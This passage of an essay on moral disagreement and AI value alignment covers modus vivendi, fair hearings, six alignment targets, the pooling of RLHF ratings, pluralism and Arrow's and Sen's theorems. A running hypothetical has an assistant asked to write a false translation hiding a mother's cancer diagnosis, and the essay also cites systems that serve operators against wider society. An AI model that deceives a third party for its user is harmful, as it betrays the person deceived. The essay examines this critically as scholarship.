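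The Danish survey also cannot show what would happen if Danes agreed much less, because everyone in it lived in the same society and differed only in how much agreement they thought there was. Comparisons between countries include societies with different amounts of agreement, but those societies also differ in wealth, history and corruption, and researchers cannot allow for every difference. All this research measures trust, solidarity or prosperity, whereas Devlin was worried about whether a society would survive.

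### Peace without moral agreement

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British political philosopher John Gray argued that people with common institutions can live together peacefully without common values. He thought politics should aim only at a modus vivendi, or peace by compromise. As a value pluralist, he did not expect any one system of government to be ideal. The Ottoman Empire, for example, let Christian and Jewish communities run their own courts for marriage and inheritance, while a modern republic may have one secular law for everyone.

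Mehta (1997) replies in *Pluralism After Liberalism* that under modern conditions any "half-decent" modus vivendi will look more liberal than Gray supposes. This seems right, at least for a large city. Separate religious courts work best when people stay in the community they were born into. If a Christian marries a Jew, or either of them loses their faith, they need a court that will hear them as individuals.

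Rawls objected that a modus vivendi is unstable because it depends on a balance of power. His example was sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Each side would tolerate the other only while it was too weak to win. People who support toleration for moral reasons, as in an overlapping consensus, should keep supporting it even if their side becomes stronger.

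Whether two religious groups keep the peace can depend on the balance of power, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose each group values peace at 5 points, victory at 10 and defeat at 0, and loses 3 points by fighting, whoever wins. A group with probability *p* of winning can expect 10*p* − 3 points from a war, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.8. Two equally strong groups will therefore keep the peace, but one will attack if its chance of winning rises to 90%.

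The same example also supports a reply to Rawls. If the groups trade and intermarry for fifty years, they may come to value peace at 7 points. War is then never worth more than peace, because even certain victory would bring only 10 − 3 = 7. Rawls himself thought that a modus vivendi could deepen in this way, as people who first accepted toleration reluctantly came to value it for its own sake. A defender of Gray can add that moral support for toleration is not permanent either, since people can change their religion or lose patience with their opponents. Catholic and Lutheran princes made the Peace of Augsburg in 1555, and it kept most of Germany out of religious war for about sixty years. Its collapse in 1618 supports Rawls, but sixty years of peace was a considerable achievement for people who considered each other heretics.

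Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, raises two further problems for Gray. First, members of a warrior class may prefer domination, or even a glorious defeat, to peace. In the numerical example, a group that valued peace at only 2 points would attack whenever its chance of winning was above one half. Second, people who do want peaceful coexistence may disagree about what it is. One group may consider church bells or a call to prayer at dawn a normal part of sharing a town, while another considers them an intrusion.

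Prospect's *What is a liberal society?* asks whether people would obey the law reliably enough without a common moral understanding behind it. Fear of punishment is probably not enough, because nobody can watch every taxpayer. Breidahl and Gustavsson argue instead that most people will do their part if they expect others to do the same and expect officials to be impartial. This requires confidence in other people's conduct and in public procedures, but not necessarily agreement about how to live.

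### Hearing the other side

Hampshire (1996), in *Justice Is Conflict*, argued that people with different moralities can share a way of settling disagreements, such as one about church bells. He thought conflict was normal both in a person's soul and in a city, whereas Plato had thought justice was a kind of harmony in both. A woman deciding whether to move abroad considers the reasons for and against, and a court or a parliament does much the same in public. Everyone has weighed reasons privately, so everyone can understand why a public decision should follow an argument between the two sides.

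Hampshire thought different societies could use different procedures. Philosophy Now's *Sir Stuart Hampshire* explains that he wanted institutions to respect procedures that were locally established and familiar. One town might settle the dispute about bells in a council meeting and another by asking respected elders, as long as both sides had a chance to speak. The losers only have to accept that they had a fair hearing, even if they still disagree about the bells. Accepting this is easier if they expect to win sometimes.

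According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Hampshire thought that even dictators need some fair hearings to achieve their own aims, because they have to listen to generals and admirals who disagree. This shows that hearing several opinions is useful everywhere, but not that people everywhere think they owe their opponents a hearing, since a dictator who listens to his admirals may never listen to his prisoners. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?*, whose title quotes the Latin maxim "hear the other side", argues that Hampshire failed to give this principle a universal foundation, and proposes to base it on an idea of procedural equality that everyone in a conflict of values could endorse. That would rule out hearing the admirals but not the prisoners, but it requires more agreement than Hampshire's argument did, since many societies have denied women or slaves an equal hearing.

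There is less direct evidence about procedures than about values. The Danish surveys did not ask whether people agreed on how to settle disputes, but Breidahl and Gustavsson did ask immigrants and their descendants whether they trusted the police, the courts and other public institutions to treat them fairly. Unlike with trust in other people, those who believed that Danes shared their values were more trusting, and so were those who supported gender equality. People may find it easier to trust a procedure when they expect the officials who run it to think as they do, in which case procedures would depend on shared values more than Hampshire hoped. Or people whom officials have treated well may conclude that Danes share their values, in which case fair procedures would help to create a belief in shared values.

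Inviting someone to a hearing can also settle part of a dispute before anyone speaks. Hampshire's principle suggests that a hospital's ethics committee should invite the woman with pancreatic cancer to speak. By inviting her, the committee would already have decided against her family, just as a doctor would by asking her what she wants to know.

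## Whose values an AI system should follow

An AI assistant usually has only what its user tells it and answers within seconds, whereas a hospital's ethics committee can invite a patient to speak before it decides anything. If a relative asks the assistant for help hiding a diagnosis from a patient, the patient may never know about the request.

AI alignment is the problem of making the goals or values of AI systems fit human values and interests (Nyrup, 2026, *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*). *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into the technical question of how to make a system reliably follow a set of values or principles and the normative question of which ones it should follow. An alignment target is whatever developers want a system to conform to, such as a user's wishes, a list of values or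 a set of rules.

The choice of target has practical consequences because so many people use the same few systems. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If one in a million asked for help hiding a diagnosis, there would be a thousand such requests a month. A doctor who conceals bad news too readily affects only her own patients, but a company that changes its assistant's behaviour changes the answer for all thousand families. The company also cannot decide every case in advance because, as *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can list all the possible uses and outputs of a general-purpose model.

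### Six alignment targets

The simplest target is a list of values that nearly everyone accepts. Companies often want their assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and few people would object to any of these. Gabriel reports that Anna Jobin and colleagues analysed 84 documents on AI ethics in 2019 and found that the documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Defenders of such a list can say, as Bok did of hers, that it is short so that everyone can accept it. But Jobin and colleagues also found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Private companies had written the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented. The convergence is therefore weak evidence of what users of AI systems think.

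Developers could instead build in one moral doctrine. A utilitarian would want AI systems to create the most happiness for everyone capable of it, while a Kantian would want them to follow only principles that people could rationally will as universal laws. Supporters can say that a system with the right doctrine would have condemned slavery even where nearly everyone accepted it. Gabriel replies that each of the leading Western doctrines either has strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much undecided. He adds that someone who did find the true doctrine could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. He also notes that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, is closer to utilitarianism than to a theory of rights. Engineers could therefore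 favour utilitarianism without having argued for it.

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, prefers a third target, fair principles that people can accept from within different moral views. One of the three ways he considers for finding them is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, such as human rights. Nearly everyone supports rights against violence, but those rights leave many questions open. Rights to goods such as health care would give an AI system more guidance, but fewer people support them. Another way is to ask what people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own beliefs or social position. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and probably under human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most.

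The remaining way is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting. This can fail even with three voters. Suppose they are choosing between telling patients a diagnosis, letting families decide, and asking patients first whether they want to know. The first voter ranks these tell, family, ask; the second, family, ask, tell; and the third, ask, tell, family. Telling beats letting families decide, letting families decide beats asking, and asking beats telling, each by two votes to one. Every option loses to another, so majority voting doesn't produce a winner.

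Gabriel and Geoff Keeling later argued that "helpful, honest and harmless" gives a system too little guidance when its actions affect several people, and that developers owe those people a justification. They concluded that the system should follow whatever principles a fair process produces.

A fourth target is each user's own values, within limits. Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to help people flourish but worry that this could become paternalism, so they distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that others impose. A man who wants to stop gambling might ask his assistant to talk him out of placing bets, while another might want one that simply follows instructions. Letting users decide seems right for choices that mainly affect them. Gabriel's analysis shows that developers still have to decide what to follow, because what a person says, what she means, what her behaviour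 suggests, what she would want if she were better informed and what is good for her can all differ. People with few opportunities may also have learned to want little.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fifth target, the norms of the system's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant respects the values behind a person's requests and does not pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard. If the person wants to harm others, it may try to dissuade them or refuse to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of system to negotiate its norms, and they think some people's views should sometimes count for more. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over an assistant that reproduces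 their stories, even though most users might enjoy it.

The last target is local norms. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) propose replacing alignment with appropriateness, which depends on the setting. An app for writing comedy can use swear words that would be unacceptable in an app for a kindergarten teacher. They argue that a single standard for all settings would produce a bland system that pleases nobody. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), the same group rejects what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics under ideal conditions for discussion. It recommends giving AI systems more information about their setting, letting communities customise them, updating them as norms change,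 and dividing authority over them among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

Their main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested in 2004 that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. His definition covers only wishes that would converge, so it does not strictly assume that all of them would. But the less people's wishes would converge, the less guidance the AI would have.

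Leibo and colleagues also doubt that developers could write a neutral list of shared values. Using Walzer's distinction between thin and thick morality, they argue that people feel violations of their own culture's rules just as strongly as violations of rules every culture shares, and so cannot easily tell the two kinds apart. This is a good reason for developers not to rely on introspection, but a weaker reason to give up on shared values, because researchers can look for them by comparing societies, as Curry and colleagues did.

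Local norms can also be bad, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, citing slavery and norms that discourage political discussion under a dictatorship. They answer the charge of relativism by arguing that societies can still defend widely held norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, as practical achievements that make coexistence possible. That reply works, but it means a system needs some norms from outside the community it serves.

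### A letter about a fatal illness

Suppose a man in Los Angeles uploads a hospital letter written in English to an AI assistant. The letter says that his mother, who reads only Korean, has a cancer that will probably kill her within months. He asks for a short note in Korean that lists her medicines and appointments but does not mention cancer. Then he asks for a false translation that calls her illness an ulcer. That evening, his mother photographs the original letter and asks the same assistant what it says.

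The table gives what seems the most natural answer under each target.

| Alignment target | Write the note that omits the cancer? | Write the translation that says "ulcer"? | Tell the mother what the letter says? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared values | No answer | No answer | Probably yes |
| One moral doctrine | Kantian: perhaps. Utilitarian: depends on the effects | Kantian: no. Utilitarian: depends on the effects | Kantian: yes. Utilitarian: depends on the effects |
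| Fair principles | Only if she prefers not to know | Probably no | Yes |
| The user's own values, within limits | Yes | Yes, unless it counts as harming her | Yes |
| Norms of the system's role | Depends on the role | Probably no | Yes |
| Local norms | Depends on the community | Depends on the community | Depends on the community |

Honesty, kindness and family loyalty are all on the list of shared values, and the son can appeal to at least two of them. Kant thought people may withhold some things but may not lie, even out of kindness, so a Kantian would treat the note and the false translation differently. A utilitarian would have to predict whether the mother will find out and whether she would use her last months differently if she knew. The utilitarian should also consider that patients may stop trusting the assistant's translations if it helps a thousand families this way every month.

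People behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether they would be a patient who wants the truth or one who dreads it, so they might choose a rule that lets each patient decide. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine similarly entitles people to know what information others hold about their health and respects their wish not to know. The son may object that this rule puts the patient's choice above the family's, as he could object to a doctor who asked her directly.

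Following the user's own values gives the strangest result. The assistant would help the son deceive his mother in the afternoon, when he is the user, and then undo the deception in the evening, when she is. A limit on harming others would prevent this only if the concealment harms her, which the son denies.

Under role norms, the answer depends on the assistant's role. A hospital interpreter has to translate everything, but a family's helper might reasonably write a note about medicines, as a friend who spoke Korean might. A general-purpose assistant does both jobs, and people would have to agree which norms apply when the jobs conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people have not agreed, a system can follow norms they would hypothetically agree to, and that people who still disagree can often use separate systems. They recognise that disagreement is more dangerous when a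 system's actions seriously harm other people. Separate systems would not help here, because the son's system would still affect his mother.

An assistant that follows local norms still has to decide which community counts as local. The hospital probably tells patients their diagnoses, but this patient's family does not want the patient told. Korean Americans in Los Angeles may also disagree about this, since those surveyed by Blackhall and colleagues were almost evenly divided. Leibo and colleagues expect such conflicts at the boundaries between communities and want institutions to manage them, but the assistant has to answer before any institution has considered the case.

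Most requests are easier than this one. Under any of the six targets, the assistant would normally have to refuse to help the son forge his mother's signature on a will, but it could explain how to store her medicines.

### Why a list of values is not enough

The first row of the table illustrates a general argument against using a list of shared values as the whole alignment target:

1. Nearly everyone the system serves accepts the values on the list.
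2. To choose an action, the system also needs a way to rank the values, classify the situation, decide whom the values cover and predict what will happen.
3. People who accept the same list differ on these matters.
4. In some cases, these differences lead them to incompatible verdicts about what the system should do.
5. The list is compatible with more than one of those verdicts.
6. In those cases, the list therefore does not determine what the system should do.

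The first premise is plausible for a few values, such as honesty and helpfulness, which people in many countries rate highly. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) defends something like the second. It notes that "Be helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it, because the system still has to decide which principle comes first in each case. A developer could add that harmlessness always comes first, but the target would then be more than a list of values, and fewer people would accept it. For example, many would want an assistant to explain a dangerous but useful medicine.

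Surveys about telling patients the truth give some support to the third and fourth premises, as does Barrett and colleagues' finding that people on Yasawa and in Los Angeles differ in how much they blame a man for poisoning a well by accident. The evidence is incomplete because researchers have seldom measured both people's values and their verdicts on the same case. The fifth premise also has limits, because a list of values does exclude some verdicts. Somebody who called the false translation honest would have misunderstood the word. But the list doesn't exclude the son's view that kindness matters more than honesty here.

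The argument does not depend on value pluralism. Even if there is one correct way to rank honesty and kindness, a list that only names them does not include that ranking. The argument also does not show how often the problem arises. If people reason differently but nearly always reach the same verdict, a short list might work well enough for most of what an assistant does.

### Whether a system can learn the rest

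An engineer might reply that nobody has to write down how values apply, because a system can learn this as well. Leibo and colleagues give a supporting example. In 2016, AI researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. A modern language model has learned the difference from human writing, and someone can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Models have also learned that being honest does not require telling a stranger that his baby is ugly. Where people apply a value in the same way, a system can learn from them how to apply it, which the list did not specify.

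An AI system that learns people's values also learns where they differ. In Blackhall and colleagues' survey, about 72% of all respondents thought a doctor should tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis, but fewer than half of the Korean Americans did. A system that followed the overall majority would tell the patient, while one that followed the majority of the Korean Americans would not. More data might make both figures more accurate but would not show which majority the system should follow.

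A better system could learn how each individual applies the values. But even if it could predict perfectly that the son would conceal the cancer and that his mother would want to know, it would still have to act on one view or the other. It could follow a rule that patients decide about their own diagnoses, but somebody has to choose that rule, and the son's family might reject it. Gabriel argues more generally that what people do or believe cannot by itself show what they ought to do, since they may be mistaken.

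Learning from how people treat one another is also limited because people may judge an AI system differently from a human. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that studies have found that people do not always judge the two alike. Someone might forgive a son who lies to his dying mother but not a company whose product writes the lie for him. If so, a system that copied what a good son would do could still behave in a way that most people condemn.

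Spizzirri argues that if values are incommensurable, a system can choose between them only by giving them hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a human every time. But Raz's account also allows for judging that one value matters more in a particular case without having weights for every case, and a system might learn to make such judgments from people who make them well. Spizzirri's worry that a value's meaning may change as a system develops is more convincing. He imagines a system whose developers want it to be transparent, meaning that it explains itself clearly. If it becomes able to give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, "transparent" will have two meanings that the developers never had to separate. He concludes that developers must keep revising a system's values, and that this matters most for systems that act with little supervision.

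According to the McCusker Institute's *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, Ruth Chang thinks existing AI systems facing a choice between two options have to select one or pick arbitrarily. She wants them to recognise hard choices, where the options are on a par (neither is better, but they are not equal either), and ask for human input. For example, an assistant might tell a patient that two treatments are on a par, one offering more time and the other more comfort, and ask which she wants to commit to.

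Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, objects that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, and he asks which human values Chang has in mind. His objection misses her point, because a system can weigh many possibilities and still fail to recognise that two of them are on a par. His question is harder to answer. Chang's proposal suits a patient choosing her own treatment, but the son's request makes it unclear whom the assistant should ask.

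### Who may decide

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, separates two levels of choice. First-order choices are about which values to build into a system and how to define and measure them. Second-order choices are about who has legitimate authority to make the first-order choices, and by what process. In a talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), she lists first-order choices that developers make, including whether "values" means helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty or something else, whom to ask about them, whether to have people compare pairs of answers or state principles, and how to combine conflicting views. She thinks developers usually base these choices on implicit assumptions about legitimacy, with little justification.

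Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to diversity hides an approach that follows one set of values. A company might, for instance, consult people in fifty countries about whether its assistant should make jokes, but let three employees write the rule about medical secrets. She recommends "value cards" that record the choices behind a system. These would let outsiders see who had decided about medical secrets, but would not let them change the decision.

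She also argues that there is no single correct way to implement value pluralism, and that treating one approach as good for everyone contradicts pluralism. This seems hasty, because someone can believe both that there are several basic values and that one procedure for dealing with them is best, as Hampshire did when he defended hearing both sides.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) likewise treats alignment as a problem of governance. He borrows the economists' model of a principal who delegates a task to an agent, as a shareholder does to a manager. AI systems have many principals, including developers, users and other people the systems affect. A system could have a well-specified objective and be easy to monitor but still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is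 "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost", and he wants institutions that let affected communities contest the answer. The mother in Los Angeles cannot contest a false translation that she believes, so somebody would have to represent patients like her when the company writes its rules.

Even members of a well-represented group may disagree. The Australian research group MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an argument by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov about three leading alignment methods: collecting moral judgments from large numbers of people, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow written principles. Schuster and Kilov argue that where people reasonably disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe the system's answer is correct, or makes it politically legitimate for the system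 to give that answer.

Their two standards can favor different procedures. A panel of experienced nurses might be more likely than a public vote to reach the right answer about the letter, but the vote might have more authority over people who disagree with the result. A human doctor often cannot prove that her answer is correct either, but she works under laws that a parliament passed, and her patients can complain to a regulator or find another doctor. The challenge may therefore be less severe for an AI system that works under similar laws and has real competitors. Such a system still cannot avoid the challenge just by refusing controversial requests, because refusing to write the son's note also takes a side.

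Choosing who should decide can be as controversial as the decision itself. If people disagree about whether users, patients, voters or companies should decide, they need another process to settle that, and they could disagree about that process too. In practice, this regress stops at institutions that people already obey, such as courts and legislatures. A company therefore has a reason to follow any existing law on medical information. The law is less useful as a guide to handling a note between a son and his mother, which it mostly doesn't regulate.

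### Whether alignment has to define the good

Some AI researchers think that much of this debate is not about alignment. In a 2020 talk, Tan Zhi-Xuan argued that the field had a narrow set of philosophical assumptions and should learn from other traditions, including Confucian and Buddhist philosophy. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this would be urgent if researchers planned to define "the good" and then have a superintelligent system pursue it and nothing else. His own aim was a general method for building systems that carry out a specific task the way people meant it. Researchers with such a method do not need to define the good. Markets, governments and public pressure can determine how people use the systems, as they do with other technologies.

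Zhi-Xuan answered that a system needs common sense to understand what people mean, and that common sense includes social and moral sense. Learning it might be about as hard as defining the good, especially for personal assistants, whose tasks have no clear boundary. Shah pointed out that children learn common sense without any theory of ethics. He also thought mistakes about common sense are less dangerous, because a system that does a limited task sensibly can tolerate some errors. A system that pursues a definition of the good as hard as it can may do terrible things if the definition is slightly wrong.

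Shah's confidence that systems could learn common sense has held up well, since language models now understand most ordinary requests. His point about error is also a good reason not to tell any system to maximise one of the six targets without limit. But understanding a task does not settle whether to do it. The son's request is clear, and an assistant that writes the translation he meant has succeeded by Shah's standard. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes such cases, in which a system does what its operator intends but works against the interests of the wider society, and proposes jointly aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value.

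Shah could say that the gap is a matter for governance, which he considers important but separate. The dispute is partly about words, but it also matters in practice, because the people who build an assistant have to give it some policy on such requests before any law or market has responded. If they tell it to do whatever the user means, they have chosen to have it follow the son's values in the afternoon and his mother's in the evening.

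## How AI systems have been fitted to people who disagree

Developers cannot write a policy for every request like the son's, so they mostly train assistants on people's judgments about particular answers. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters read two or more answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

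### How pooled ratings hide disagreement

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about a patient with incurable cancer. Sixty prefer the answer that her doctor should tell her, and forty prefer the answer that he should leave that to her family. The raters might be split into sixty who firmly hold one view and forty who firmly hold the other. Or all 100 might find the question close, each with a 60% chance of picking the first answer. A standard reward model can't distinguish these cases, because it gives each answer one score for everybody and attributes the remaining differences to chance. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *Position* that this treats human variation as noise, although the variation contains information about what different people want.

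Training can then turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. In a common type of reward model, the first answer's score would exceed the second's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), training that works perfectly multiplies the model's original odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in scores and β measures how strongly training favours high scores over keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Here e^gap is 1.5, so a model that originally gave the two answers equally often will give the majority's answer 60% of the time if β is 1, 88% if β is 5, and 98% if β is 10.

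This is useful when the minority is mistaken. If forty raters misread the safe dose of a medicine, the assistant shouldn't recommend the wrong dose to 40% of patients. But the method works the same way when nobody is mistaken. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a Stanford lecture, Sorensen (2025) gave the example of asking a model for a random number. Raters think 7 looks the most random, so the model almost always picks 7.

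The result also depends on who the raters are. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model: 53% were Southeast Asian, 89% had been to university and 47% were aged 25 to 34.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model could do better. Suppose 60% of a population think doctors should always tell patients a diagnosis, 30% think doctors should first ask patients whether they want to know, and 10% think the family should decide.

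An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so it would explain all three rules to anyone who asked. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may also exclude answers for reasons such as safety. Somebody has to decide whether 10% is significant, and a threshold of 15% would remove the family's rule even if most of one community supported it. A threshold that is too low creates false balance, such as presenting a fringe theory about vaccines next to the medical consensus. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers should check a model's list of views against those people actually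 hold, because a varied list could still omit some of them.

A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a particular outlook on request. If a user explained that her family makes medical decisions together, the model would give the third rule and the reasons people who accept it have for it. Developers have to decide which outlooks to allow, and may want to exclude hateful ones. They also risk stereotyping people. A model that always recommended concealment to Korean Americans would misrepresent nearly half of those in Blackhall and colleagues' survey.

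A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. In 1,000 separate conversations, it would recommend telling the patient in about 600, asking first in about 300 and letting the family decide in about 100. A researcher needs this to simulate an opinion poll, but it is a strange way to give advice. A randomly chosen person would have a 46% chance (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) of hearing her own view, compared with 60% if the model always gave the majority's answer. Sorensen and colleagues do not recommend this kind of pluralism for every purpose, and they ask which population a general assistant should match.

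All three definitions work better for opinions than for actions. An assistant can describe three views of disclosure to the son in Los Angeles, but it must still decide whether to write the false translation. Steering it to his outlook would favour him over his mother. Matching the population would mean writing the translation for some sons and refusing others who made the same request.

### Whether training narrows the range of views

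In his 2025 lecture, Sorensen reported that post-training, which includes RLHF and comes after a model learns to predict text, affects the three kinds of pluralism differently. It tends to increase Overton pluralism because raters often like balanced answers, but it often reduces distributional pluralism. Its effect on steering is mixed, since it makes models better at following instructions but can also make their answers less varied.

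Experiments by Dierking and colleagues help explain the loss in steering. The researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each end of six dimensions, they trained copies of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4) to favour answers from that end. The models soon chose the favoured answer to nearly every new question, including questions about work and family, topics the researchers had left out of the training.

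With more training, the models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when the researchers told them to. Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. In most cases, the model also failed when the researchers asked which answer matched the other outlook. For example, a model trained to favour individualism could no longer reliably pick out the collectivist answer. When the researchers briefly trained Llama-3.1 to recognise both sides' answers, its success at both recognising and following the requested outlook rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its original default. Part of this improvement may have occurred because the extra training questions were worded much like the instructions telling the model which outlook to follow.

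Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained their models on one side of each question, whereas companies combine many aims in training. The models also stayed able to argue for the other side in their own words for some time after they stopped choosing that side's answer from a list. The experiments therefore show how training can damage a model's ability to represent other views, but not how much it has damaged that ability in any commercial assistant.

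Evidence about models that people use is less controlled. Ghosh and colleagues report that post-training reduced the entropy of answers, a measure of how spread out they are, by about half in several families of models. They also describe research in which language models simulated 277 professional philosophers and produced agreement on questions that divide the real ones. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured how far training to follow instructions moved models on a map of values, and found a shift of 6.03 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.18 for the older Llama 2 7B. This suggests that the training changed the newer model's values more, although a large shift does not by itself mean a narrower range.

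Ghosh and colleagues want assistants to show users several characters with different outlooks side by side. This might encourage people to think for themselves. But Ghosh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents changed people's opinions more than one agent did, so if all the characters agreed, they could put more pressure on a user than a single assistant.

Dierking and colleagues propose changing the training itself. Developers would choose a target share for each view, and the model would be trained to score highly while staying close to those shares. In the ideal case, each view's share is proportional to p^(1−α) × q^α, where p is its share under ordinary training, q is its target share, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the target. Suppose ordinary training would produce the three rules on disclosure 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the time, and the target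 is 60%, 30% and 10%. If α is 0.9, the shares become about 68%, 24% and 8%. In preliminary tests on a small model, a practical version of the method moved answers closer to the target on one cultural dimension while increasing the score on another.

### When majorities go round in a circle

Developers who want one rule for everybody might combine people's rankings. A majority cycle like the one among three voters can also occur in a large population. Suppose three groups rank the rules on disclosure as follows:

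| Share of population | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Tell the patient | Let the family decide | Ask the patient first |
| 35% | Let the family decide | Ask the patient first | Tell the patient |
| 25% | Ask the patient first | Tell the patient | Let the family decide |

Whichever of the three rules the developers choose, a majority would prefer another. People prefer telling to letting the family decide by 65% to 35%, letting the family decide to asking first by 75% to 25%, and asking first to telling by 60% to 40%.

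Three familiar voting methods produce three different winners here. If people vote only for their first choice, telling wins with 40%. If they vote first between telling and letting the family decide, and then between the winner and asking first, asking first wins. The Borda count gives each rule two points for every first choice and one for every second choice. Per 100 people, letting the family decide wins with 110 points, against 105 for telling and 85 for asking first.

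The last result matters for AI because pooled ratings work like a Borda count, according to research by Siththaranjan and colleagues cited in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026). Engineers who pool ratings might therefore choose a voting method without noticing. If raters from these groups compared every pair of rules equally often, a reward model would give the highest score to letting the family decide, although 65% of the raters would rather tell the patient.

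The cycle depends on the 40% who rank "asking first" last. If they saw it as a compromise and ranked it second, it would beat telling by 60% to 40% and letting the family decide by 65% to 35%. Majority voting cannot produce a cycle when everyone places the options on the same line and prefers those nearer to their own position. People may see disclosure this way, but they are less likely to agree on a single line when a choice involves honesty, family authority and cost at once.

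### What the impossibility theorems assume

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result in 1951. He considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. He required that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too, and that the combined order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Every method that meets both conditions makes one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

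The Borda count breaks the last condition. In the example, it ranks letting the family decide above telling, but that order would reverse if asking first were removed as an option. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule allows developers to use RLHF while treating every rater equally. This is misleading, because the Borda count does treat raters equally. Developers who use it give up the last condition instead, which they can reasonably consider less important.

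Arrow's theorem also assumes that people only rank options. If developers could measure how strongly each person cares, and compare this between people, they would have more information to combine. This is hard to do fairly, since people might exaggerate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the opposite difficulty, that people may find some options incomparable. Someone who thinks two treatments are on a par cannot give the complete ranking that the theorem requires.

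The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with even a little personal liberty. Suppose an assistant has a genetic test result that concerns both Anna and her brother Ben, and it can tell Anna, tell Ben or tell nobody. Anna would like nobody to know, but she would rather hear the result herself than have her anxious brother hear it. Ben thinks somebody should know, preferably Anna. If each may decide whether to hear the result, telling nobody ranks above telling Anna, because Anna doesn't want to hear it, and telling Ben ranks above telling nobody, because Ben would rather hear it than have nobody know. Telling Ben therefore ranks above telling Anna, even though both of them would rather the assistant told Anna than Ben.

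Sen's theorem assumes that people may have any preferences, including about each other's personal choices, that unanimous preferences must prevail, and that at least two people each have the final say over some personal choice. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* concludes from this that a democratic form of RLHF cannot protect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater. This is true if the protection must hold whatever preferences people have. But there would be no conflict if Anna and Ben cared only about what they themselves heard, or if Ben gave up his say because he knew Anna's wishes.

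Henselmans, Libert and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in *Unified AI Alignment Is Impossible* (2026), arguing that no single system can be fairly aligned with several stakeholders. Libert and colleagues explain that the argument does not cover every case, because paradoxes like Sen's cannot arise when all the stakeholders prefer the same option and everyone with authority over the decision permits it. The argument therefore applies only when stakeholders disagree or their wishes conflict with somebody's authority, and it assumes a demanding idea of fairness that respects both preferences and authority. The letter about the mother's cancer meets the first condition, since she and her son want different things. But even if no system can be fair to everyone in every case, some answers may be fairer than others, and refusing to write the false translation might be fairer than writing it.

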